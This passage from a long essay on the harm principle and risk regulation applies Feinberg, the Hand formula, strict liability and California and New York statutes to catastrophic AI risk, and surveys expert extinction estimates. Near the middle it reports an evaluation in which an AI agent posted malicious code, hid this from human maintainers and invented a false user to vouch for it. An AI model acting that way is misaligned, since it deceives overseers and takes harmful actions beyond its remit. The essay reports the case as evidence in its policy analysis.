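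Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), gives reasons for extra precaution that don't depend on future generations. A catastrophe can do damage beyond the first deaths if hospitals, food supplies and governments fail. People pay more for insurance than they expect to get back because they would rather lose a little every year than risk ruin, and a society can reasonably do the same. Where nobody can estimate the probabilities, Sunstein thinks it may be right to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that the precautions aren't ruinously expensive or catastrophic in themselves. That rule could require closing the radio club, so it too needs a test of which dangers are plausible enough to consider.

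Irreversibility is a further reason for caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be worth giving up some benefit to keep a choice open when one expects to learn more. A town that leaves a wetland alone this year can still build on it next year, but it can't get the wetland back once it has built. Sunstein applies the idea to regulation, and extinction is its extreme case, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. He also warns that precautions can themselves cause irreversible harm, as when someone dies waiting for a delayed medicine.

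The risk of extinction also weakens the usual argument for going by expected harm, which is that it leads to fewer deaths over many decisions. Hansson accepts this argument for seat belts, where chance evens out over thousands of accidents. It doesn't even out for nuclear war, because no later decisions can make up for losing everything once. A state may therefore be more cautious about extinction than *p* × *g* requires.

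Catastrophes short of extinction need separate treatment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an event could kill billions or destroy civilisation without ending the species, since people live in many places and don't all depend on the same infrastructure. Survivors might recover from mass death, so anyone whose argument rests on the gravity of extinction must also make a case for how probable extinction is, and it is less probable than mass death.

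### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

Many specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several per cent or more, though they are often estimating different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. Disempowerment here includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

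Between May and June 2026, for a more recent survey called *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) and members of the public how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of this happening by 2100 if AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if AI could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. The first, slower scenario looks less plausible than it did in June, after the run of mathematical results that AI systems produced in autumn 2026.

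Some people outside AI research are also worried. *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of national security professionals in which 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes it in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

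Some individual researchers put the risk much higher. In public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (reported in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a takeover, as he defined it, AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die", but his definition doesn't require that.

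A few days later, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other personal estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 per cent without giving a date.

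AI systems give similar estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the extinction-or-disempowerment question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas the middle nine-tenths of the human researchers had ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. More expensive models tended to give higher answers, but newer ones did not. Kauk doesn't treat the answers as independent judgments, since the models have probably learned from published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Because the models were trained on much the same material, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 experts would be.

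The sceptics mostly dispute the steps that would lead to catastrophe. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, expects developers to improve AI gradually and to find countermeasures as they go. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out his reasoning from a podcast interview. He thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much as filters block spam, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The paper compares him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

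The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI systems can improve themselves explosively, because good ideas get harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear a loss of control, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) they list his article among what may be the strongest sceptical arguments. Recent progress has so far gone against the sceptics, though it is still far from explosive. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the previous two years, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

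### Judgments in place of frequencies

An estimate of 5 per cent is 50 million times larger than one in a billion. It is far above any cut-off that regulators use, and taking it seriously doesn't require accepting fanaticism. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, replies this way to people who compare concern about AI to Pascal's wager. The lowest estimates in the surveys support him. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Grace and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. That is still about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today, without counting future generations.

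The more serious objection is that these numbers are judgments. An insurer who says that 1 in 1,000 houses will burn down has records of fires, but nobody has records of superintelligent AIs. Hansson distinguishes decisions with known probabilities from those with unknown ones, and warns that an expert's exact figure doesn't make an unknown probability known. The expert may be wrong, and for everyone else that possibility can be a large part of the risk.

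The answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. That is twice the median for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, although the broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one. In a public survey linked to the 2022 tournament, people gave far lower answers when the question used odds and examples of rare events instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that experts were less susceptible to this effect because they had considered the subject before.

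The estimates also depend on who answers. Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted took part, according to AI Impacts, though the team found that most groups responded at similar rates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate among people at a Harvard talk about a book predicting extinction rose from about 50 per cent to 70 per cent during the event.

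No one can yet identify the reliable forecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament and found no correlation between accuracy and views on existential risk. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. They gave 2.3 and 8.6 per cent chances, respectively, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to distrust their low estimates of AI progress, but it doesn't show how dangerous that progress will be.

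The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They appeal to the liberal principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Bengio partly agrees. He compares the surveys to economists' long-range predictions, and thinks they can't guide policy on their own but should be considered alongside arguments about how AI might become dangerous.

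That seems right, and it means we again need evidence of a mechanism, of which there is some. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts Christiano's example of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public software site. When human maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a false user to vouch for the code. This is good evidence that an AI system can deceive people in pursuit of a task. The evidence is much thinner for the later steps, in which such systems gain enough power to defeat every attempt to stop them. A regulator who uses the median of 5 per cent is relying on experts' guesses about those steps. But even if the experts have overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the chance is still 1 in 2,000, and that chance of failure would be ample reason to inspect a dam.

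## How the value of an activity counts in its favour

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg holds that the more valuable a dangerous activity is, both to the people who engage in it and to everyone else, the more reasonable it is to run the risk of harm. If the activity is extremely valuable, it can be reasonable to run risks up to the point of "clear and present danger", a phrase he borrows from American free speech law. By this rule, a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure may not be enough reason to demolish a dam that supplies a city with water, though it is ample reason to inspect it.

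This rule, like his rules about gravity and probability, is only ordinal. Under it, a reservoir has a stronger claim to stay than an ornamental lake behind an identical wall, but there is no measure of how much stronger. The rule also doesn't settle what makes an activity valuable or who should decide.

### Five factors in a reasonable risk

Feinberg analyses the value of risky conduct more closely in *Harm to Self*, which deals with the risks people run with their own lives. Someone who has time to think, he writes, should consider five things:

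1. How probable is the harm?
2. How grave would it be?
3. How probable is it that the risky act will achieve its goal?
4. How important is the goal?
5. How necessary is the risk, given the other ways of reaching the goal?

A risk is more reasonable when its goal is more important or more likely to be achieved, and when there is no safer way to achieve it. *Legal Paternalism* (Feinberg 1971) borrows distinctions about risk from an article on negligence by the American legal scholar Henry Terry. Terry was writing about people who endanger others, and courts still weigh much the same factors.

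Feinberg says it is unreasonable to drive at 60 miles per hour through a 20-mile-per-hour zone to get to a party on time, but it may be reasonable to drive at 50 to get a pregnant woman to a maternity ward. The main difference is the importance of the goal. Whether the second driver is right to speed also depends on the other factors. Over two miles, driving at 50 instead of 20 saves less than four minutes. Most labours last for hours, so the time saved rarely matters, and an ambulance crew could look after the mother on the way. But if she is bleeding heavily and the nearest ambulance is half an hour away, those minutes could save her life.

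A risk can be unreasonable even if the goal is important and the method is sure to work. Another of Feinberg's examples is someone who cuts off an arm with a power saw, and risks bleeding to death, to cure an infected finger. The amputation would certainly remove the infected finger, but antibiotics would probably cure it with far less risk.

### Discounting the benefits

The benefits of a risky project should be weighted by how likely they are, just as its harms are, and should count only if people could not have had them without it. Its defenders may overlook this and weigh the full value of its goal against a mere chance of harm.

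Feinberg's factors help to work out *c*, the value of the benefits and liberty lost through restraint, which the multiplication reading compares with expected harm. Suppose the goal has value *b*, the risky activity has a probability *q* of achieving it, and a harmless alternative has a probability *r*. If people would turn to the alternative, a ban loses only the difference between the two:

*c* = (*q* − *r*) × *b* + *l*

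Here *l* is the value of the liberty lost.

A hypothetical laboratory wants to grow a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine that would save 10,000 lives. If the virus escaped, it would kill a million people. Leaving liberty aside, saving 10,000 lives for certain would justify at most a 1 in 100 chance of an escape (10,000 / 1,000,000). If the project has only a 10 per cent chance of producing the vaccine, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 in 1,000. If the same scientists could instead use a harmless strain with an 8 per cent chance of success, the dangerous virus would add only 2 percentage points, or 200 expected lives, and the limit would fall to 1 in 5,000.

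These calculations are crude, partly because a safer route seldom brings exactly the same benefit. If using the harmless strain would take three years longer, people would die of the disease in the meantime, and their deaths count in favour of using the dangerous strain. Necessity is therefore usually a matter of degree. The same will be true of frontier AI if less general systems could deliver some of the promised cures, but more slowly.

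Many ethicists also think avoiding harm to people is more important than benefiting them, as Johnson and colleagues note in discussing public health. This view seems most plausible when the benefit is pleasure or profit. It is less obvious when the benefit is saving lives, but even then, the family of someone killed by a virus that escaped from a laboratory has a complaint against the laboratory, while the family of someone who dies of a naturally occurring disease usually has none. A laboratory that expects to save 1,001 people and kill 1,000 has therefore not made a convincing case for going ahead.

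The presumption in favour of liberty requires the official to show that the virus is dangerous. Once the official has done so, it seems fair to ask the laboratory for evidence that the vaccine is likely to work and that the harmless strain wouldn't do, since its scientists know far more about both than the official does. They should at least be able to explain how the experiment would lead to the vaccine, just as the radio club's neighbour should have to explain how a greeting would lead to extinction.

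### From risks to oneself to risks to others

When a risk falls only on the person who takes it, that person decides what the goal is worth. Feinberg calls the goal's worth to that person "the intimately personal factor" and doubts that any outsider could calculate whether climbing Everest is worth the danger. Outsiders can more easily judge how likely and how grave the harm is, and whether the climber could reach the same goal more safely. Even if a climb is extremely dangerous, Feinberg thinks the state may stop it only if the risk is so plainly unreasonable on these points that it suggests the climber isn't thinking rationally.

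He means this to protect people whose values look foolish to others. Some people prefer a short and exciting life to a long and careful one, and he thinks forcing them to be prudent would deny their autonomy. In *Legal Paternalism*, he favours a reading of Mill in which people are sovereign over their own lives, much as a country is sovereign over its territory.

Speeding is an awkward example of a risk to oneself, since a car that hits a pedestrian usually hurts the pedestrian far more than the driver. If a driver sincerely values a party more than their own life, that might be a good enough reason to speed on an empty private road. On a busy street, letting each driver decide what the journey is worth would allow those who think their own journeys most important to drive fastest. The pedestrians can't have the final say either, because they gain nothing from the party and would have no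 reason to accept any risk for it.

Somebody else, normally a legislature, therefore has to decide how much the goal counts, and it has to judge kinds of conduct in advance. Many countries exempt ambulances and fire engines from speed limits, but none exempts drivers who are late for a party. Drivers' preferences are still evidence of how much a speed limit burdens them, but they no longer determine how much the goal counts.

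### Whether a liberal state may rank activities by worth

Many liberals think the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life, so it shouldn't favour opera over motor racing. Perfectionists disagree, and think governments may encourage people to live well, for example by funding the arts or taxing gambling. Tahzib notes that an important objection to perfectionism is that it violates the harm principle, because the state would interfere with choices that harm nobody. But if more valuable activities are allowed to carry larger risks, officials who apply the harm principle to risky conduct also have to decide which activities are more valuable.

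This became a practical dispute during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020 the governor of New York, Andrew Cuomo, limited religious services in the worst-affected areas to ten people. Businesses that the state classed as essential, including liquor stores and acupuncturists, faced no such limit. The US Supreme Court blocked the restrictions on worship in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought the only explanation for the difference was that the state judged worship less essential than what people did in secular places. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, defended the rules on the ground that services were riskier, because people at a service gather in large groups and speak and sing indoors for a long time, whereas most shoppers come and go.

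Sotomayor compares risks instead of ranking religion against shopping, and officials can often settle much of a question this way. But they still have to judge value. A crowded supermarket can spread a virus too, and the state kept supermarkets open because people need food.

Liberals can reply that food is useful on almost any view of a good life. The political philosopher John Rawls built a theory of justice around such "primary goods", including income and basic liberties, which people want whatever their other aims. A state can let ambulance drivers take larger risks than party guests without judging medicine nobler than dancing, because people who prefer dancing also need ambulances. European law also gives some shared interests special weight. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law and AI, cites a 2002 EU court ruling that precaution requires authorities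 to put health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. The liberal reply works well for clean water and vaccines, but less well for worship, art and exploration, which matter enormously to some people and very little to others.

The state could instead count how much an activity matters to the people who do it, without asking whether they are right to care. A pilgrimage might then justify as much risk as a factory. But it is hard to measure how much people care. Measuring what they would pay favours the rich, and asking them gives everybody a reason to exaggerate.

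Feinberg considers both the personal importance and the social value of offensive conduct. Simester and von Hirsch quote a passage in which he says that if nearly everyone is intensely offended by conduct with "hardly any countervailing personal or social value", banning it seems reasonable even when their sensibilities are unreasonable. This reasoning worries neutral liberals, because a majority can easily see no value in the customs of a minority it dislikes. Risky conduct raises the same worry, since legislators could dismiss an unfamiliar religious ceremony as pointless and ban it over a small fire hazard.

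Another option is to leave value out altogether. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) sets out a "paradigm of reciprocity" for deciding who should pay for accidents. Under it, liability depends on how much risk the parties impose on each other and whether there is an excuse, but not on how useful their conduct is. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, but a pilot who flies over a house endangers the people inside, who pose no comparable danger to the pilot, so the pilot should pay if the plane crashes into it. This is an attractive rule for compensation, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what to ban. It would treat a speeding ambulance like a speeding party guest, and it would count against almost every dam, because the people downstream pose no comparable danger in return.

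Complete neutrality therefore looks impossible, but the objection is strongest when the benefits depend on a contested ideal, and much weaker when they are things like food or a cure for a disease.

### The interest in liberty

Neutral liberals want to protect, among other things, the freedom to choose an activity. This freedom counts in favour of even a pointless Sunday drive, because people have an interest in deciding how to live, even when they decide badly.

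An activity can also have great social value without anyone having much of a liberty interest in it. If a government cancels its own plan for a dam, the public may lose a great deal of water, but the government hasn't coerced anybody. Restricting a private company is a harder case, because its owners and staff have a real interest in the freedom they would lose. But the company can't claim a larger liberty interest just because its product would benefit millions of people, since that benefit already counts as social value and would be counted twice.

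The loss of value and the loss of liberty depend on different features of a restraint. A speed limit may make someone driving to a party miss the first hour, which reduces the value of the trip, but they remain free to go anywhere. Taking away their driving licence would restrict their liberty much more, even if they have no plans that week.

Fecundity, Feinberg's term for how many further options a choice opens, helps to explain why. A driving licence gives access to jobs, shops and friends in other towns, while permission to drive at 60 down a residential street adds almost nothing. *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* uses the same idea to compare the liberties of different people. Someone who takes a stranger's car in an emergency leaves the owner stranded for a while. Feinberg suggests this could be the lesser evil if the liberty the owner loses is less fecund than the one at stake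 in the emergency.

Judging an activity by its fecundity, meaning the further options it opens, is more neutral than ranking activities by worth, because an official can count options without approving of them. That makes fecundity a useful check on officials' tastes, but not a fully neutral one, since they still have to judge how important the options are. In 1979 the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor illustrated the difficulty by comparing Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had so few traffic lights that its people may have faced fewer restrictions on their daily movements than Londoners did. Nobody would conclude that Albania was the freer country, because practising a religion matters far more than crossing a junction without stopping. Fecundity also leaves out some things that matter. A dying person's wish to see the sea once more opens no further options,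 but it would be cruel to treat it as trivial.

### "Clear and present danger" as a ceiling

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes introduced the phrase "clear and present danger" in *Schenck v. United States* (1919). Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official in Philadelphia, had helped send leaflets opposing the draft to men awaiting military service. The opinion, reproduced in Open Casebook's *First Amendment*, allows the government to punish words that "create a clear and present danger" of evils that Congress has a right to prevent. The Court upheld Schenck's conviction.

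Holmes argued for more protection for speakers later that year in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, where he wrote of "the present danger of immediate evil". Kendrick (2019), in *On "Clear and Present Danger"*, points out a tension between this rule and Holmes's claim in the same dissent that the best test of an idea is whether it wins acceptance in the market. If an idea is dangerous because people might accept it, the rule lets the government step in just as they begin to accept it.

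Feinberg extends the phrase "clear and present danger" from speech to any extremely valuable activity. He seems to mean that people who do such work may run large risks but may not create a clear and present danger. One problem is that this limit doesn't take into account how serious the harm would be. In May 2011 the US Army Corps of Engineers blew open a levee at Birds Point, Missouri, and flooded about 130,000 acres of farmland to protect the town of Cairo, Illinois, and other places along the rivers. The damage to the farms was certain and immediate, so the limit, taken literally, would have forbidden the flooding. But officials had evacuated the area, and losing crops and some houses was better than risking whole towns.

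Chief Justice Vinson objected to the imminence requirement for a different reason in *American Communications Association v. Douds* (1950), a case about a law that pressed union officers to swear they were not Communists. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site, he called it "an absurdity" to demand proof of imminent danger to the nation when a law had little effect on speech and protected a substantial public interest. He may have underestimated how much the oath burdened union officers, but his general point is sound.

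The ceiling is also too permissive for harms that nobody can stop once they are present. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a rabbit virus on Wardang Island, off South Australia, as a way to control wild rabbits on the mainland. They kept the animals in quarantine, but the virus escaped, possibly carried by flies, and reached the mainland that October. It killed millions of rabbits, which delighted many farmers because rabbits destroy pasture, but the government had lost the chance to decide whether to release it. Before the escape, the danger on any given day was probably too small to call clear and present. Afterwards, closing the laboratory would not have stopped the virus. If it had killed people, a rule that waited for a present danger would not have protected them.

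One could repair the ceiling by counting a danger as "present" once any further delay would lose the last good chance to prevent the harm. For an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, that point may come a few minutes before the attack. For a cracked dam, it comes as many weeks before the collapse as engineers need to lower the reservoir. For a virus that can spread by itself, it comes before the experiment begins. This reading keeps the best reason for Holmes's test, which is that the state should wait while gentler remedies could still work.

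It also means that the state has to act on weaker evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that Sunstein's case for precaution, which he calls the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", would justify regulating the existential risk from AI without conclusive evidence of the threat. That is hard to reconcile with Feinberg's wording, which suggests that extremely valuable work may continue until the danger is clear. For irreversible harms, Feinberg's own rules about gravity and probability give a better limit than his ceiling does.

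The state can respond to early and uncertain evidence with restrictions short of a ban. On Wardang Island it could have required insect-proof pens or a test site farther from the coast, and the scientists could still have found out whether the virus worked.

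## How the law applies the balance, from negligence to AI statutes

Courts weighed the risks of conduct against its value long before Feinberg did, mostly to decide who should pay for accidents. The best-known formula comes from Learned Hand, who also wrote the test for dangerous speech that the Supreme Court adopted in *Dennis*.

### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges around a pier in New York harbour when the *Anna C*, a barge carrying government flour, broke loose. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull, and the barge sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore the previous evening and not come back. If he had been aboard, he could have reported the leak, and nearby boats with pumps could have saved the barge.

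In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving the barge unattended, although a tug's crew had also been careless. He made the answer depend on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*.

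Hand never put figures into the formula. The harbour was full of wartime traffic and crews were constantly shifting barges, so an accident was fairly likely. He thought it fair to expect a bargee to be aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss. In another case two years later, he doubted that courts could ever measure the probability or the injury, and thought they could only sometimes measure the burden.

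Few precautions eliminate a risk, so in practice one compares a precaution's burden with the reduction in expected harm. Suppose a new AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 billion harm, perhaps by helping criminals shut down a country's banks. Extra safeguards would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000. Expected harm would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million, so the safeguards are worth up to $10 million for each year the model is in use. If they cost $6 million and the model will be used for one year, a developer who leaves them out is negligent.

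Benefits lost through delay are part of the burden too. If adding the safeguards delays the release by a month, and hospitals lose $5 million in benefits in that time, the burden rises to $11 million and leaving the safeguards out is no longer negligent. But this argument is easy to abuse. If the hospitals could use an older model for that month, they might lose only $1 million, which lowers the burden to $7 million. And if the new model will stay in service for three years, the safeguards prevent $30 million of expected harm for the same month's delay.

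The Hand formula applies the multiplication reading of the sliding scale to one precaution at a time, and it has the same faults. It doesn't account for how thinly a risk is spread across people, and it adds together different people's gains and losses, which many philosophers reject.

### Justified risks in tort and criminal law

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American case law in volumes called Restatements. Courts don't have to follow them but often do. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a risky act is negligent if the risk outweighs "what the law regards as the utility of the act". Utility depends on the social value of the interest the act serves, the chance that the act will advance it, and whether a less dangerous course would do as well. These are close to the last three of Feinberg's five factors, and both lists owe a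 good deal to Henry Terry.

New York's highest court had decided a similar case in 1871. A man named Eckert ran onto a railway track to save a small child from an approaching train. He threw the child clear, but the train killed him. The railway argued that his own negligence should defeat his widow's claim. The court disagreed, although it would have called the same act negligent if he had only been trying to save property.

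The Model Penal Code applies a similar balance to crimes. Under the Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The purpose of the conduct matters. In an example from the drafters' commentary, a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient is not reckless if the surgeon reasonably believes the patient has no safer chance.

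It is less clear whether a very small chance of a very grave harm can be "substantial". If the word covers gravity as well as probability, a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutting down the banks might be substantial, even though the same chance of spoiling a picnic surely isn't. If "substantial" instead sets a minimum probability, the Code departs from the sliding scale for the kind of harm that people fear most from AI.

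Criminal liability requires more than negligence under the Hand formula. A developer that skipped a $9 million safeguard that would have prevented $10 million in expected harm would be negligent, but few people would call that a gross departure from lawful behaviour. The higher bar seems right, because a criminal conviction harms a person much more than having to pay compensation.

### Why a valuable activity may still have to pay

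In a negligence case, someone who took reasonable care pays nothing. Under *strict liability*, people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American courts impose it on "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. The Restatement's 1977 volume lists six factors for identifying these activities, quoted in full in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007). The first five are how likely harm is, how great it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, whether the activity is common, and whether it suits the place. The sixth is how far the activity's "value to the community is outweighed by its dangerous attributes".

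The sixth factor could exempt a valuable business from strict liability. In the Restatement's example, if a town's livelihood depends on cement plants, courts may treat the plants as normal there, despite the harm their dust can do.

The *Restatement (Third)* dropped this factor. Under its test, the activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A comment quoted in *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (Simons 2009) states that the value people derive from an activity "is not a direct factor".

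The change makes sense. Suppose a city needs a railway tunnel that can only be dug by blasting. The tunnel's value is a reason to permit the blasting, and a careful contractor isn't negligent. But if a rock goes through a neighbour's roof, the tunnel's value doesn't explain why the neighbour, rather than the railway and its passengers, should pay for the repair. If the tunnel is worth more than the damage, the railway can compensate the neighbour and still be better off. Having to pay also gives the contractor a reason to consider blasting less or blasting elsewhere, options that a court would seldom examine in a negligence case.

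This reasoning assumes that whoever runs the activity can charge for most of the good it does. Vaccine makers can't, because a vaccine also protects people who never buy it. In the 1980s lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market, and in 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without requiring proof of fault. Developers of medical AI could make a similar case for sharing the cost of compensating victims, but the victims would still have a claim.

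The common-use requirement is harder to defend. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, calls it "a serious mistake of policy" because it exempts from strict liability every dangerous activity that many people engage in (Shavell, 2024). It would also make AI cases depend on how a court describes the activity, since using AI is common but only a handful of companies train frontier models.

### Liability for harms too large to pay for

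The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, like blasting or keeping a tiger. He accepts that ordinary damages would not be enough. An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it and its insurers could pay for.

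In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts "pull forward" liability for a catastrophe by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of a related accident that does $50 million of damage. The catastrophe accounts for $100 million of expected harm that the developer would never pay for. If the court in the smaller case added $10 billion in punitive damages, the 1 in 100 chance of having to pay them would add the missing $100 million to the developer's expected liability.

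The company would then have a financial reason to apply the Hand formula itself, since any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented would save the company money. This form of restraint is attractive to a liberal because no official has to decide what the model is worth, and a developer who thinks the benefits justify the risk may go ahead at its own expense.

The practical difficulties are serious, though. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award in this example is 200 times the compensation. The court would also need a credible estimate of the chance of catastrophe. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil asks technical researchers to help lay the groundwork. A $10 billion award might bankrupt some developers, which is one reason for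 insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Harvard College (2026) listed these requirements as part of Weil's proposal when announcing a talk by him.

Weil also concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability works badly if a catastrophe is unlikely to come with a smaller warning accident. It also doesn't deal with a company that speeds up a race and so leads its rivals to be careless. He still wants liability at the centre of AI governance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is his reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

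They seem to have the stronger argument about catastrophic harm. Liability relies on the developer's own estimate of the risk, so the developer most likely to go ahead is the one that underestimates it. That matters less when a court can correct the mistake afterwards, which would be impossible after human extinction.

### From bans to disclosure in California and New York

California and New York both tried to forbid unreasonable risks from frontier AI, but both enacted laws that mainly require disclosure. The table compares how the state texts and the European Union's code for AI developers treat harm, likelihood and benefits.

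| Rule | Harm | Likelihood | Main restraint | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage from AI cyberattacks or crimes, or comparable harm | "Unreasonable risk" | Ban on release | In the findings |
| RAISE Act, New York, as signed (2025) | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | "Unreasonable risk" | Ban on deployment | Absent |
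| SB 53, California (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Publication and reporting | In the findings, which call for balance |
| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same, plus registration | In the findings |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | "Systemic" harm to health, safety, rights or society | Estimated by the developer | No release until the risk is "acceptable" | In the recitals |

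California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train. It did not define "unreasonable", but it listed considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with those of similar companies. The list did not include a model's potential benefits. However, the bill made the listed considerations "relevant but not conclusive", and "unreasonable" is a word from negligence law, so a court might well have weighed the benefits anyway.

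In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size, even when people used them for basic tasks, and so might hold back useful innovation while missing smaller models that were just as dangerous. He was right that larger models aren't always more dangerous. But his complaint about basic tasks is weaker, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

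Exactly a year later California enacted SB 53 (2025), which also uses training computing power to determine which models it covers, but restrains developers differently. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law instead requires companies only to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

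SB 53's findings call for policy to "balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks", but the law does not require developers to do that balancing or set a maximum risk. A developer must follow its own published framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million, so the company in effect writes the rule that the state enforces. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to this and prefers the ban in New York's original RAISE Act, which would have given the state recourse against a company that failed to protect the public.

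New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. If a person used a model to do harm, the harm counted only if that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a model gave terrorists a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a working biological weapon, an attack would be foreseeable but hardly probable. On a literal reading, the law would not have covered that attack however many people it might kill, although the sliding scale is meant for harms that are unlikely but severe.

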